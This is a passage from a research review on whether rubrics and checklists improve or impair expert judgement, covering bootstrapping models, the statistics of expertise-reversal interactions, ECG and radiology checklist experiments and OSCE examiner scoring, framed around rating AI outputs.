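According to Dawes, the model beat the clinician it imitated in 26 of the 29 cases. The clinicians' average C was only 0.08, so they picked up only a little that a weighted sum could not. The simple formula, which works like a very short rubric, beat every clinician. Goldberg does not report results separately by experience, so we can't tell from the study whether experience reduced the formula's advantage.

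Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings also removed most of the inconsistency. A model of the averaged ratings scored 0.33, compared with 0.35 for the averaged ratings themselves. A developer could therefore average several experts' overall ratings to gain consistency without losing what the experts know beyond the list. However, several experts cost far more than one expert with a rubric.

The small improvement from 0.28 to 0.31 is normal. Colin Camerer's *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) concludes that models of judges slightly outperform the judges under almost any realistic conditions.

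Dawes shows that the judge's weights matter surprisingly little. In one example, 80 psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by peers. Their predictions correlated 0.33 on average with the actual grades, while formulas fitted to the judges' predictions reached 0.50. Formulas with random weights of the correct sign reached 0.51, and a formula with equal weights reached 0.60. If rubrics work the same way, designers need to choose the right criteria but can worry less about whether accuracy counts for 0.5 or 0.4 of the total.

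However, the judges in these studies had little or no information that the formula lacked. Dawes limits his claim to cases in which the person and the formula use the same measurable information, and a clinician with only 11 numbers has few chances to notice anything else. A physician who rates a chatbot's answer reads the whole text, which a rubric reduces to a few scores. The physician's C could therefore be much higher than 0.08.

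On average, models of judges have had less advantage over experts than over novices. Karelaia and Hogarth put the gain at 0.11 for novices and 0.01 for experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies in which people received feedback or training, and found gains of 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts across 52 tasks. The benefit appears to shrink with expertise. For the average expert, the benefit of perfect consistency roughly cancels out the loss of knowledge that the model leaves out. But a model of a judge reproduces the judge's mistaken weights, so a good rubric could still help experts where a model of them would not.

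Kaufmann and Wittmann then corrected their figures for measurement error and other distortions, which reversed the order, giving 0.22 for experts and 0.17 for novices. They conclude that the evidence on expertise is inconsistent. But the table of corrected figures also lists uncorrected ones for a slightly smaller set of tasks, 0.13 for experts and 0.02 for novices, which is nearly the reverse of the main analysis. The table's column headings may have been switched. If so, the correction would not change the original order.

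Only one study in their collection compared experts and novices on the same tasks, and it had too few people to settle the question. Two experts and two students forecast temperature and rainfall, and the models did no better than the forecasters on any of the four tasks.

### Does analysing a judgement make it worse?

Many protocols ask raters to think about the parts and then form their own overall judgement, rather than replacing that judgement with a formula. Analysing the parts first might make that judgement worse.

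Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested this by having 49 college students rate strawberry jams. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students tasted five jams, and before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of students who had not analysed the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who had listed reasons.

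In a second experiment, which comes closer to using a rubric, Wilson and Schooler had 243 students choose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that listing reasons made people focus on poor criteria, while evaluating many attributes made all the courses seem more alike. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) add that people's attitudes can shift towards whatever reasons come to mind. For example, a jam's chunkiness is easy to put into words, even if it has little to do with how much someone enjoys the jam.

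In lens model terms, analysis led the students to use worse weights, which lowered G. These students were not experts, so the results count against the idea that structure always helps novices. A good rubric might avoid this harm because it supplies the criteria and combines the scores arithmetically. The students who listed reasons had to think of their own criteria, and those who evaluated every attribute still had to combine their evaluations in their heads. Raters who score ten criteria on a rubric and then give a free overall rating also have to combine the scores in their heads.

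The jam experiment has several weaknesses. Most of the students wrote their reasons only after tasting all five jams, so they may have mixed up the flavours. Five students in an early version gave reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed more closely with the experts', but five people are too few to prove much. The students may also have adjusted their ratings to fit the reasons they had just written. Finally, liking a different jam from the experts is not a mistake, whereas approving a dangerous medical answer is.

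Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made a related but more ambitious claim, that people make better complex choices if they are distracted for a few minutes than if they deliberate. In one early experiment, 60% of distracted participants picked the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated. The MIT Press Reader reports that in a later experiment with almost 400 participants, about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had deliberated. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, looked for conditions that would produce the effect and reported further failures to replicate it. These experiments didn't repeat the jam study, so they don't refute it, but they weaken the general case for judging without deliberation.

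Neither line of research compared experts with novices in the experiments described here. In *When should I trust my gut?*, Dane, Rockmann and Pratt (2012) compared intuitive with analytic judgement among people with low and high expertise. They ran two laboratory experiments, one on basketball and the other on a very different subject, using tasks that cannot easily be split into parts. Intuition performed better relative to analysis when people had more expertise.

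This is the direction an expertise reversal requires, but the result is relative, so analysis may have made the experts less accurate, or it may have helped the novices and left the experts unchanged. Analytic thinking is also less structured than a rubric, which specifies what the rater should look for and how to add it up.

The type of task matters as well. According to Boston College, the researchers recommend intuition for broad evaluations that do not contain smaller decisions, in a subject the person knows in depth. A rubric for such a task would probably have a low Re, because much of what matters would not fit into separate criteria. A low Re lets an expert with modest extra knowledge do better unaided. Reviewing a legal memo involves both kinds of task. A lawyer can check each citation separately, but has to read the whole memo to judge whether its argument would persuade a court.

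## What would a real reversal look like in the data?

Suppose a company wants to know whether a checklist for judging AI-written tax memos helps lay raters but hinders tax lawyers. It recruits 50 of each and gives the checklist to a random half of each group. Everyone judges the same 50 memos as sound or unsound, and the company compares their verdicts with gold labels that someone else produced without the checklist. Statisticians call this a crossed design because it tests each level of expertise both with and without the checklist. Because assignment is random, the 25 lawyers who use the checklist should otherwise resemble the 25 who don't.

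The four average accuracies give the protocol's effect on novices, its effect on experts, and the difference between those effects, which statisticians call the interaction. If lay raters' accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and lawyers' accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, the effects are +10 and −5 points and the interaction is 15 points. A benefit that only shrinks with expertise also produces an interaction, so the company also has to show that the lawyers' loss is larger than chance would explain.

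*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) describes a simple test. The researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the effect, in each group. If one interval lies entirely above zero and the other entirely below, the reversal is statistically significant at the 5% level. Suppose raters' accuracy has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points within each of the four groups. The interval for lay raters runs from about +5.3 to +14.7 and the one for lawyers from about −9.7 to −0.3, so the result only just passes, and it would fail with 20 raters in each group instead of 25.

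A common mistake is to test each group separately and conclude that the groups differ if only one effect is significant. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists it as one reason so many studies of interactions seem to succeed. In the company's study, a 6-point gain among lay raters would be significant and a 5-point gain among lawyers would not, although the gains are almost the same.

Even a well-run crossed design randomises only the checklist, not who is a tax lawyer, and lawyers may also be older, better paid or more easily bored than lay raters. VanderWeele and Knol compare this to finding that a drug's effect varies with hair colour, perhaps because hair colour is correlated with some gene. Dyeing a patient's hair would not change the drug's effect. The company could still use its result to decide who should get the checklist, but it could not conclude that teaching lay raters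 tax law would make the checklist harmful to them.

### Who gains more depends on the scale

Now suppose that the checklist helps both groups. Lay raters go from 60% to 70% and lawyers from 90% to 94%.

| Measure of the gain | Novices (60% → 70%) | Experts (90% → 94%) | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 4 | Novices |
| Share of errors removed | 25% (from 40 errors per 100 to 30) | 40% (from 10 per 100 to 6) | Experts |
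| Log-odds | 0.44 | 0.55 | Experts |

The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the number of right verdicts for each wrong one. For novices they rise from ln(60/40) = 0.41 to ln(70/30) = 0.85, and for experts from ln(90/10) = 2.20 to ln(94/6) = 2.75. Experts therefore gain more in log-odds, although novices gain more in percentage points. Researchers often analyse right-or-wrong verdicts with logistic regression, which measures effects in log-odds, so two teams with identical data could disagree about who gained more without either making a mistake.

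*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with a 100 km drive. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) had argued that psychologists care about the percentage of correct responses only as a sign of something they cannot observe, such as how much a person remembers. Because they rarely know how the two are related, they cannot tell which scale is right.

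An actual loss among experts avoids this problem, because a drop from 80% to 75% is still a drop on any scale where higher accuracy gets a higher number. Such results are rare in at least one field. Wagenmakers and colleagues looked at 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as impossible to remove by changing the scale. In many of the others, one group seemed to show no effect. That pattern would also survive a change of scale, but only if the effect were exactly zero, which is very hard to demonstrate.

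Percentage points are the most useful scale for the company's decision. Out of 1,000 memos, the checklist produces 100 more correct verdicts if lay raters use it and 40 more if lawyers do. VanderWeele and Knol recommend using such differences to decide where a limited resource will do the most good, and they advise researchers to report ratios as well. But a difference in points is weak evidence about psychology. The lawyers' smaller gain does not show that they make poorer use of the checklist, since they corrected a larger share of their mistakes.

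### Why small studies cannot settle the question

Estimating an interaction takes far more raters than estimating an average effect, as Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Let N be the total number of raters, split equally among the four groups, and let σ be the standard deviation of their accuracy within a group. The average accuracy of n raters in a group has variance σ²/n, and the variance of the difference between two group averages is the sum of their variances.

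To estimate the checklist's average effect, the researcher compares the N/2 raters who have it with the N/2 who don't. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction combines four averages, each from only N/4 raters, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large. Suppose also that the interaction is half the size of the average effect. If novices gain 10 points and experts gain 6, for example, the average effect is 8 and the interaction is 4. Measured in standard errors, the interaction is then only a quarter as large as the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of N, so making up a factor of 4 takes 4² = 16 times as many raters. With a σ of 10 points, about 50 raters would give an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, but detecting the interaction equally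 reliably would take about 800.

With only 50 raters, the chance of detecting that interaction is about 10%, and statistically significant estimates will exaggerate it. In Gelman's simulation, such estimates are on average more than three times the true value, which here means about 14 points instead of 4. If the average effect is still 8 points, a gap of 14 would suggest that novices gained 15 points from the checklist and experts only 1, when experts really gained 6.

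The factor of 16 depends on the shape of the interaction. If the checklist helps novices and does nothing for experts, the interaction is twice the average effect and takes no more raters to detect than the average effect does. A reversal is even easier to detect. If the checklist helps novices by 10 points and hurts experts by 5, the interaction is 15 points and the average effect is 2.5. Showing that the experts do worse is harder, because only the experts' data bear on it. With 25 lawyers in each condition, the 90% interval for their effect would fall entirely below zero about 55% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 50 lawyers in each condition, however many lay raters take part. If each of those 100 lawyers worked for five hours at $400 an hour, their fees alone would come to $200,000.

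Most psychology experiments are too small to reliably detect interactions, such as an expertise reversal. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* (Sommet et al., 2023) reports that the median of 159 recent studies had an 18% chance of detecting an interaction of typical size. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) cites an analysis of replication projects in which 8 of 41 interaction results replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other results, and gives small samples as a likely reason. A single small study is therefore weak evidence, whether it reports an expertise reversal or no difference between novices and experts.

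Researchers can learn more from the same number of raters by having each one work both with and without the protocol. Sommet and colleagues found that such a mixed design raised the chance of detecting an interaction by 75%, because each rater serves as their own comparison. But raters can't forget a checklist once they have used it, and if everyone works without it first, any improvement from practice will look like an effect of the protocol. Randomizing the order lets researchers check for both problems. Asking each rater to judge more memos also helps, but only up to a point, because ten lawyers who judge 500 memos each are still a sample of ten lawyers.

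### Artefacts that imitate or hide a reversal

Experts often have less room to improve. A checklist that halves everyone's errors raises novices' accuracy from 60% to 80% but experts' only from 96% to 98%. *Measuring forgetting*, a review of memory research, recommends trying out the material and adjusting its difficulty beforehand. With harder memos, lawyers might start at 80%, leaving room to show a gain as well as a loss. Limited room for improvement can make a benefit seem to shrink with expertise, but it cannot make experts less accurate.

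Gold labels can do more damage if they were made with the same rubric the raters use, because the rubric is then partly judged against itself. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that it makes a test look more accurate than it is. Suppose 10 of 100 memos are unsound only because of a problem the rubric omits. Unaided lawyers notice all 10 and judge 80 of the 100 memos correctly. With the rubric, they notice only 3 of the 10 and judge 75 memos correctly. Gold labels based on the rubric count all 10 as sound, so the scores become 70 without the rubric and 79 with it, and a real loss of 5 points looks like a gain of 9.

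Gold labels can also be biased against the rubric. If they come from other lawyers' overall impressions, they may reflect the habits and blind spots of unaided lawyers and so make the rubric look harmful. Better gold labels come from outside both methods, for example from errors that researchers planted in the memos, or from a panel with more time and access to the sources. Some memos may have no correct verdict at all. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) notes that this happens when criteria are ambiguous or raters disagree on principle. Leaving such memos out makes accuracy meaningful, but the results then apply only to clear-cut memos.

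Some studies have no gold labels and report agreement between raters instead, but shared mistakes also raise agreement. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) gives the example of raters who all follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Treating the majority's verdict as the gold label does not solve this problem, because accuracy then means agreement with the majority.

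Tax lawyers may also have a checklist of their own, on paper or in their heads. The study would then be comparing two checklists rather than structure with no structure. If the lists are similar, the company's version will seem to have no effect. If the company's list is worse, it will lower the lawyers' accuracy, and the company should let them use their own, but that result would not show that structure in general hinders experts. Researchers can check for this by asking raters how they reached some of their verdicts, which would also reveal whether those given the company's checklist used it or ticked the boxes after making up their minds.

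A group's average accuracy can change when raters leave, even if no individual's accuracy does. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), a study of online workers who label data, found that their work quality stayed constant over time and that those whose usual quality fell below the required standard tended to stop. Suppose half the lay raters are 50% accurate and half are 70% accurate, while half the lawyers are 70% accurate and half are 90% accurate. A tedious checklist might drive away half of the weaker lay raters, who find it too hard, and half of the stronger lawyers, who have better offers elsewhere. The lay average would rise from 60% to about 63% and the lawyers' average would fall from 80% to about 77%, which would look like a small reversal.

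Luck can have the same effect if researchers use raters' unaided scores to decide who counts as an expert. If everyone has a true accuracy of 80% and judges 25 memos without the checklist, the top half will average about 86% and the bottom half about 74% by chance alone. When they all judge a second set with a checklist that does nothing, both halves will average about 80%, so the "experts" seem to lose 6 points and the "novices" to gain 6. Researchers could avoid this problem by using professional qualifications or a separate test of knowledge to identify experts.

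### Checks for reading a study

- Did both novices and experts work with and without the protocol, and did chance decide who used it or in what order?
- Did the experts' own accuracy fall, or did they only gain less than the novices?
- Did the researchers test the difference between the two effects directly, and does the result depend on the scale?
- How many experts took part, as opposed to how many verdicts they gave?
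- Who made the gold labels, and did they use the protocol or see the raters' verdicts?
- Did the experts have room to improve?
- What did the raters without the protocol actually do?
- How many raters dropped out of each group, and how did the researchers decide who was an expert?

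## Do checklists help experienced clinicians find their own mistakes?

The most direct tests of expertise reversal in judgement are experiments in which doctors read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One ECG can show several problems, so researchers can count how many a doctor missed or wrongly added. The doctors looked for mistakes in their own readings, whereas a rater looks for mistakes in someone else's work.

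Matthew Sibbald of the University of Toronto ran several of them with Anique de Bruin and Jeroen van Merrienboer of Maastricht University. They knew the research on expertise reversal in learning, and worried that a checklist might make experts abandon their own better methods. They expected a list to harm experts who used it while reading an ECG, because they would follow it before forming an opinion, but not those who first read the ECG in their usual way and then used the list only to check their reading.

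### Fifteen cardiology fellows

Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013), in *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, tested both predictions with 15 cardiology fellows, who are doctors training as heart specialists. The fellows had 8 to 11 years' experience of ECGs, and they read 18 difficult ones from a textbook. The checklist had five points:

1. Calculate the heart rate.
2. Scan the whole strip to confirm the rhythm.
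3. Consider whether each chamber of the heart is enlarged, one at a time.
4. Look for signs of a recent or long-standing lack of blood supply.
5. Check three standard time intervals within the heartbeat.

A cardiology fellow already knows to look at everything on the list, so it could only act as a reminder. Everyone went through the same four stages in the same order.

| Stage | ECGs | Task | Errors per ECG |
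|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–12 | Read as usual | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1–6 again | Check the reading without a list | 1.66 → 1.63 (1.8% corrected) |
| 3 | 7–12 again | Check the reading with the list | 1.51 → 1.21 (19.2% corrected) |
| 4 | 13–18 | Read new ECGs and check them, knowing the list from the start | 1.08 |

Checking without the list made little net difference, with 8 of 89 readings improving and 7 getting worse. With the list, 19 of 89 improved and 4 got worse. The fellows spent longer on each check when they used the list (63 seconds against 35), but their ratings of mental effort were not statistically significantly higher (3.7 against 3.3 on a nine-point scale). The ratings therefore show no clear sign of the extra load that cognitive load theory predicts.

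Sibbald and colleagues withheld the checklist until stage 3 so that nobody could use it too early. But by then the fellows had already practised checking six readings, which may explain part of the improvement. The statistical tests also treated every reading as if it came from a different person, which overstates the certainty of a result based on only 15 people.

The researchers had predicted that stage 4 would produce the most errors, because the fellows knew about the list before they began to read, but it produced fewer than stage 1. This is weak evidence that early use is safe, because the fellows had more practice by then and the new ECGs may have been easier. (The ECGs appeared in random order, but it isn't clear whether they were also assigned to stages at random.) The fellows also checked their stage 4 readings with the list before handing them in. If knowing about the list had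 made their first impressions worse, the check could have corrected the resulting errors before they were counted.

The fellows said they already used something like a checklist for about two thirds of the ECGs they read at work, so the researchers' list probably fitted their habits well. An expert with a very different method might find the list harder to use.

### Medical students, residents and fellows

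The next experiment, reported in *Finding and fixing mistakes* (Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2014), included less experienced people. The participants were 16 medical students (novices), 20 internal medicine residents (intermediates) and 8 cardiology fellows (experts). The checklist now consisted of questions, such as "Did I get the rate right?", and had a sixth point about the axis, the overall direction in which electrical activity spreads through the heart. Everyone read ten ECGs and then checked each reading with the list.

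| | Novices | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors over ten ECGs before checking | 32.4 | 30.5 | 16.5 |
| Errors fixed with the list | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Share of errors fixed | 8.0% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Time spent checking | 80 seconds | 57 seconds | 20 seconds |

The experts fixed 0.5 errors according to the paper's table, but 0.05 according to its text. The table is probably right, because it also shows their average falling from 16.5 errors to 16.0. The text may give the figure per ECG, since half an error over ten ECGs is 0.05 each.

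In the abstract, Sibbald and colleagues write that the list helped clinicians at all levels and that novices benefited disproportionately. More experienced groups fixed fewer errors, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = .20), and eight experts are too few to show whether the benefit depends on experience. A 95% confidence interval for the experts runs from about 1.5 errors added to 2.5 errors fixed, so the data are compatible with anything from slight harm to a benefit nearly as large as the novices'.

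Nobody in this experiment checked without a list. The fellows in the 2013 experiment corrected very little when they checked without one, but medical students might find some of their mistakes just by looking again.

The two groups of fellows also differed more from each other than the experts in 2014 differed from the novices. Both groups of fellows began with about 1.6 errors per ECG and used almost the same list, but one corrected 19% of its errors and the other 3%. The more successful group spent 63 seconds on each check, and the less successful group spent 20. Perhaps the less successful group hurried through questions that seemed too obvious to answer. If so, its small gain reflects how carefully experts use a list more than what the list can do for them.

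### What the list makes people do

Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, tracked the eye movements of 16 cardiology residents as they checked their readings of 12 ECGs. Each resident checked six with a checklist and six after simply being told to check. Before checking, they had made 1.5 errors per ECG on average. They corrected 0.27 errors per ECG with the checklist and 0.04 without it. These figures are very close to those for the fellows in 2013, and the order of the two conditions cannot explain them because it was randomized.

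With the checklist, the residents' eyes rested on more points (88 against 52) and covered more of the 12 views of the heart that an ECG provides (65% against 55%). They also spent longer checking (32 seconds against 21). The checklist may have helped by guiding where they looked or by keeping them looking for longer. A trial that allowed the same amount of time for checking with and without the checklist could separate these two explanations.

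The researchers call these residents intermediates, but the residents had probably reached much the same career stage as the "experts" of the earlier experiments. They had read ECGs for four to six years since medical school. In the 2014 paper, second- and third-year medical students had "2–3 years" of experience, so the count evidently starts at the beginning of medical school. Counted that way, and assuming a four-year degree, the residents would have had eight to ten years of experience, which is nearly the range of the fellows. None of these experiments included cardiologists who had finished their training.

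A checklist seems to help only if people can return to the evidence. Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2013), in *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis?*, had 191 internal medicine residents examine a simulator that imitates a patient's heart and lungs. All then used a checklist, but only half could re-examine the simulator while doing so. In that half, ten residents changed to the correct diagnosis and one changed to a wrong one. Among the others, two changed in each direction. Overall, correct diagnoses rose from 46% to 51%. Because every resident used the checklist, the second examination might have helped by itself. Still, a rater who works through a checklist without the AI's answer and its sources on the screen will probably gain little.

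### A larger experiment that found no benefit

A 2019 experiment came closer to the crossed design needed to test for a reversal. It included 40 first-year residents and 21 more experienced trainees (cardiology fellows or residents in at least their fourth year) from Canada, the United States and the Netherlands. They were randomly assigned to one of three ways of checking their readings of 20 ECGs.

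- One group received only a general instruction to check carefully.
- Another used a knowledge checklist covering the same features as the 2014 list.
- The third used a bias checklist, which asked whether they had fallen into a common error of reasoning, such as looking only for evidence that confirmed their first idea.

Neither checklist significantly reduced errors, and the effect did not differ significantly between the less and more experienced groups. The bias checklist did not help even with ECGs that the researchers had set up to provoke those biases, for example by adding a note that suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

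Participants changed only 97 of their 1,220 readings, and the average number of errors in those 97 went from 1.87 to 1.86. The first-year residents' changes made their readings slightly worse (from 1.92 to 2.06 errors), while the experienced trainees' changes made theirs slightly better (from 1.79 to 1.65). This is the opposite of an expertise reversal, but the difference was not significant, and the figures include participants who had no checklist.

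Three things may explain why the knowledge list helped in 2013 but not here. The experienced trainees made only 0.60 errors per ECG, compared with 1.58 among the fellows in 2013, so they had much less to correct. Each group also had only about seven of them, which would make even a fairly large benefit or harm hard to detect. Finally, everyone had practised with their list beforehand, so some may have had it in mind during the first reading. The researchers did not analyse the first readings for that reason, and a benefit at that stage would not show up in the changes people made later.

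### Checklists used during the reading

The best-known evidence that a checklist can hinder experts comes from radiology. After radiologists find one abnormality in an X-ray, they sometimes miss others that they would have noticed if the first had not been there. Researchers call this "satisfaction of search" (SOS). In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) had 20 radiologists follow a checklist as they read 57 chest X-rays. They measured accuracy as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal X-ray more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, or 0.5 if the reader is guessing.

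The radiologists scored 0.68 with the checklist. In an earlier study, readers of the same X-rays scored 0.75 while describing aloud what they were looking at. Talking had seemed to protect those readers from satisfaction of search, which gave the researchers the idea of a checklist. The result shows that following the checklist was worse than talking through one's own search. Nobody measured how well the radiologists would have done reading in their normal way.

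*A checklist*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that 18 of the 20 radiologists found the list tedious and time-consuming. The researchers suggested that it had disrupted each radiologist's own plan for searching the image, much as cognitive load theory would predict. A simpler explanation is that the radiologists had to look away from the X-ray to consult the list. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, removed that problem by having 20 radiologists work through a list aloud. The radiologists still became more reluctant to report anything else when the researchers added an artificial nodule to an X-ray. The list failed to prevent this error, but all 20 radiologists used it, so the experiment doesn't show whether it made them worse.

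Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004), in *Using Comprehensive Feature Lists to Bias Medical Diagnosis*, provide better evidence of harm. They prepared complete and accurate written descriptions of photographs of patients. Some clinicians made a diagnosis from the description alone before they saw the photograph, while others started with the photograph. Experienced clinicians who started with the description did worse at diagnosing from the photographs than those who started with the photograph. Because the descriptions were accurate, errors in them cannot explain this result. Perhaps the long descriptions gave too much prominence to features that an expert would normally ignore.

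These clinicians read someone else's description of the case, though, whereas a checklist has readers look for the features themselves. Descriptions don't always hurt experts, either. In *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, experts and medical students looked at photographs that each showed a key sign of the patient's problem. Both groups became about 20% more accurate when the researchers described that sign to them. Those descriptions covered only what mattered for the diagnosis, while Kulatunga-Moruzi and colleagues described everything. Experts may therefore benefit from a short list of relevant features but do worse with an exhaustive one.

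Novices can benefit from a checklist while reading X-rays. In *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, Kok, Abed and Robben (2017) randomly gave 20 of 40 students a checklist for reading chest X-rays. On X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the list found 50.1% of them and the others found 41.9%. The students could have used the list while reading, afterwards or both. It named common pitfalls and diagnoses that doctors often miss, so it gave students knowledge as well as a routine. A routine alone may not be enough. In an experiment described in the review *Effects of visual art observation on technical skills in novice healthcare learners*, medical students who viewed X-rays in a prescribed order did no better than students who looked at whatever caught their attention.

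A checklist did not help a group of primary care paediatricians, who were not heart specialists, recognise dangerous ECGs. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 31 paediatricians in Spain to read ten children's ECGs with or without a list of ten warning signs. Those with the list recognised 72.5% of the ECGs that indicated a risk of sudden death, and those without it recognised 79.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a list cannot make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. They also compared paediatricians with more and less than 20 years in practice, but did not test whether the list affected the two groups differently. Years in practice would be a poor measure of expertise here because a paediatrician can work for decades and read few ECGs.

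*Development and validation of a checklist* describes an experiment closer to rating AI outputs than any of these, because its participants checked plans that software had produced. Eight medical physicists reviewed radiotherapy plans, some of which contained errors. They found 68% of the errors without a checklist and then 88% with one. Physics residents, who worked in separate groups with a revised list, found 53% without it and 70% with it, but that difference was not significant. The physicists always worked without the list first, so practice may account for some of their improvement. Even so, they used the list while forming their judgements, and there was no sign that it hindered them.

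### Does timing decide whether a list harms experts?

Sibbald and colleagues (2014) argue that timing is the most important difference between their results and those of Berbaum and colleagues. This is plausible, and it fits the study of written descriptions, in which experienced clinicians did worse when a full account of the features came before their own impression. But the ECG and X-ray experiments also differed in the task, the list, the readers, the measure of success and, most importantly, the comparison. Sibbald's fellows did better with a list than without one, while Berbaum's radiologists did worse with a list than other radiologists who talked through their search. Both results could be true even if timing made no difference.

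The evidence from early use is also mixed. The fellows in stage 4 did not get worse when they knew the list from the start, and the physicists improved. To test the claim, researchers would have to give experts the same cases and randomly assign them to use no list, a list during the reading, or the same list afterwards, which none of these experiments did.

Reviews of the research do not settle the question. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, combined 26 studies of checklists and other reasoning aids and estimated that these tools can improve accuracy slightly. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, says some studies have found checklists more effective for novices than for experts, but it cites only one source. It also notes that researchers have mostly tested students and residents,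 often on difficult cases and with instructions to use the list every time. The benefit in ordinary practice may therefore be smaller. AHRQ adds that checklists take time and can lead doctors to order more tests.

There is still a practical reason to use a checklist after reaching a verdict rather than before. Once an expert has recorded a correct verdict, the list can do harm only if the expert changes that verdict, and in the 2013 experiment the fellows' readings got worse in only 4 of 89 checks. A list used first could keep an expert from reaching the correct verdict, and nobody would notice because there would be no earlier verdict to compare.

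## Do expert examiners judge better with a detailed scoring scheme or an overall rating?

Examiners resemble AI raters more closely than diagnosing doctors do, because they judge someone else's work. Medical schools have long argued about whether examiners should use a checklist or an overall rating, with most of the debate about the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates in an OSCE move through a series of rooms called stations. At each one they have a few minutes to do a task, such as interviewing an actor playing a patient, while an examiner watches and scores them.

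A checklist for an interview might include "asks about allergies" and "asks about previous illnesses", while an overall rating might run from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent). *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies that used both. The checklists had 19 items on average and the "global" forms had six, because researchers use "global" for a handful of broad scales as well as for a single overall rating. Many of these studies therefore compare detailed structure with light structure rather than with no structure.

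### Surgeons with and without a checklist

Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgical residents, in their first to sixth year of training, on eight simulated operations. Two qualified surgeons scored each operation. One filled in a checklist for that operation and then gave an overall rating, while the other gave only an overall rating.

The researchers measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when residents who do well at one station also do well at the others. If scores vary equally at every station,

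α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where k is the number of stations and r is the average correlation between two stations. The table gives the published alphas and the correlations they imply.

| | Checklist | Overall rating after the checklist | Overall rating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha over eight stations | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Implied correlation between two stations | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

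By this formula, an examination scored only by checklist would need about 17 stations, instead of 8, to reach an alpha of 0.89.

Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training. Adding the same surgeons' overall ratings raised this to 71%, so the surgeons had noticed signs of skill that the checklist totals didn't reflect. The pattern was similar when the researchers used the scores to predict independent assessments of how the operations had turned out.

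The two overall ratings matter most for the question of expertise reversal. Filling in a checklist first did not make the surgeons' overall ratings more reliable or more valid, and there is no sign that it made them worse. The checklist did harm only if the examination board used its total instead of the surgeon's overall rating. All the examiners were experts, so the study cannot show how the checklist would have affected novices.

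Some of the difference in alpha may come from the forms. Ilgen and colleagues point out that each station usually has its own checklist, but examiners use the same overall scale throughout. A shared bias can also raise alpha. If a confident manner impresses surgeons at every station, confident residents will get consistently high ratings whether or not they operate well.

### Experienced doctors who score badly on checklists

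The best-known study in this debate, *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), compared medical students on clinical placements, family medicine residents and practising family physicians at two psychiatry stations. The physicians got significantly lower checklist scores than the students and residents, but significantly higher overall ratings.

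*A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023) gives the usual explanation that experienced doctors skip less relevant steps and go straight to the main problem. Suppose a checklist awards a point for each of 20 questions. A student who asks 18 of them gets 90%, while a physician who recognises severe depression after eight well-chosen questions gets 40%.

Hodges and colleagues varied the candidates' expertise, not the examiners'. A layperson who could follow the interview would also have given that physician 40%. Their result shows that a checklist can reward the wrong behaviour, whoever fills it in. It doesn't show that expert examiners judge worse with a checklist, or that novice examiners judge better with one.

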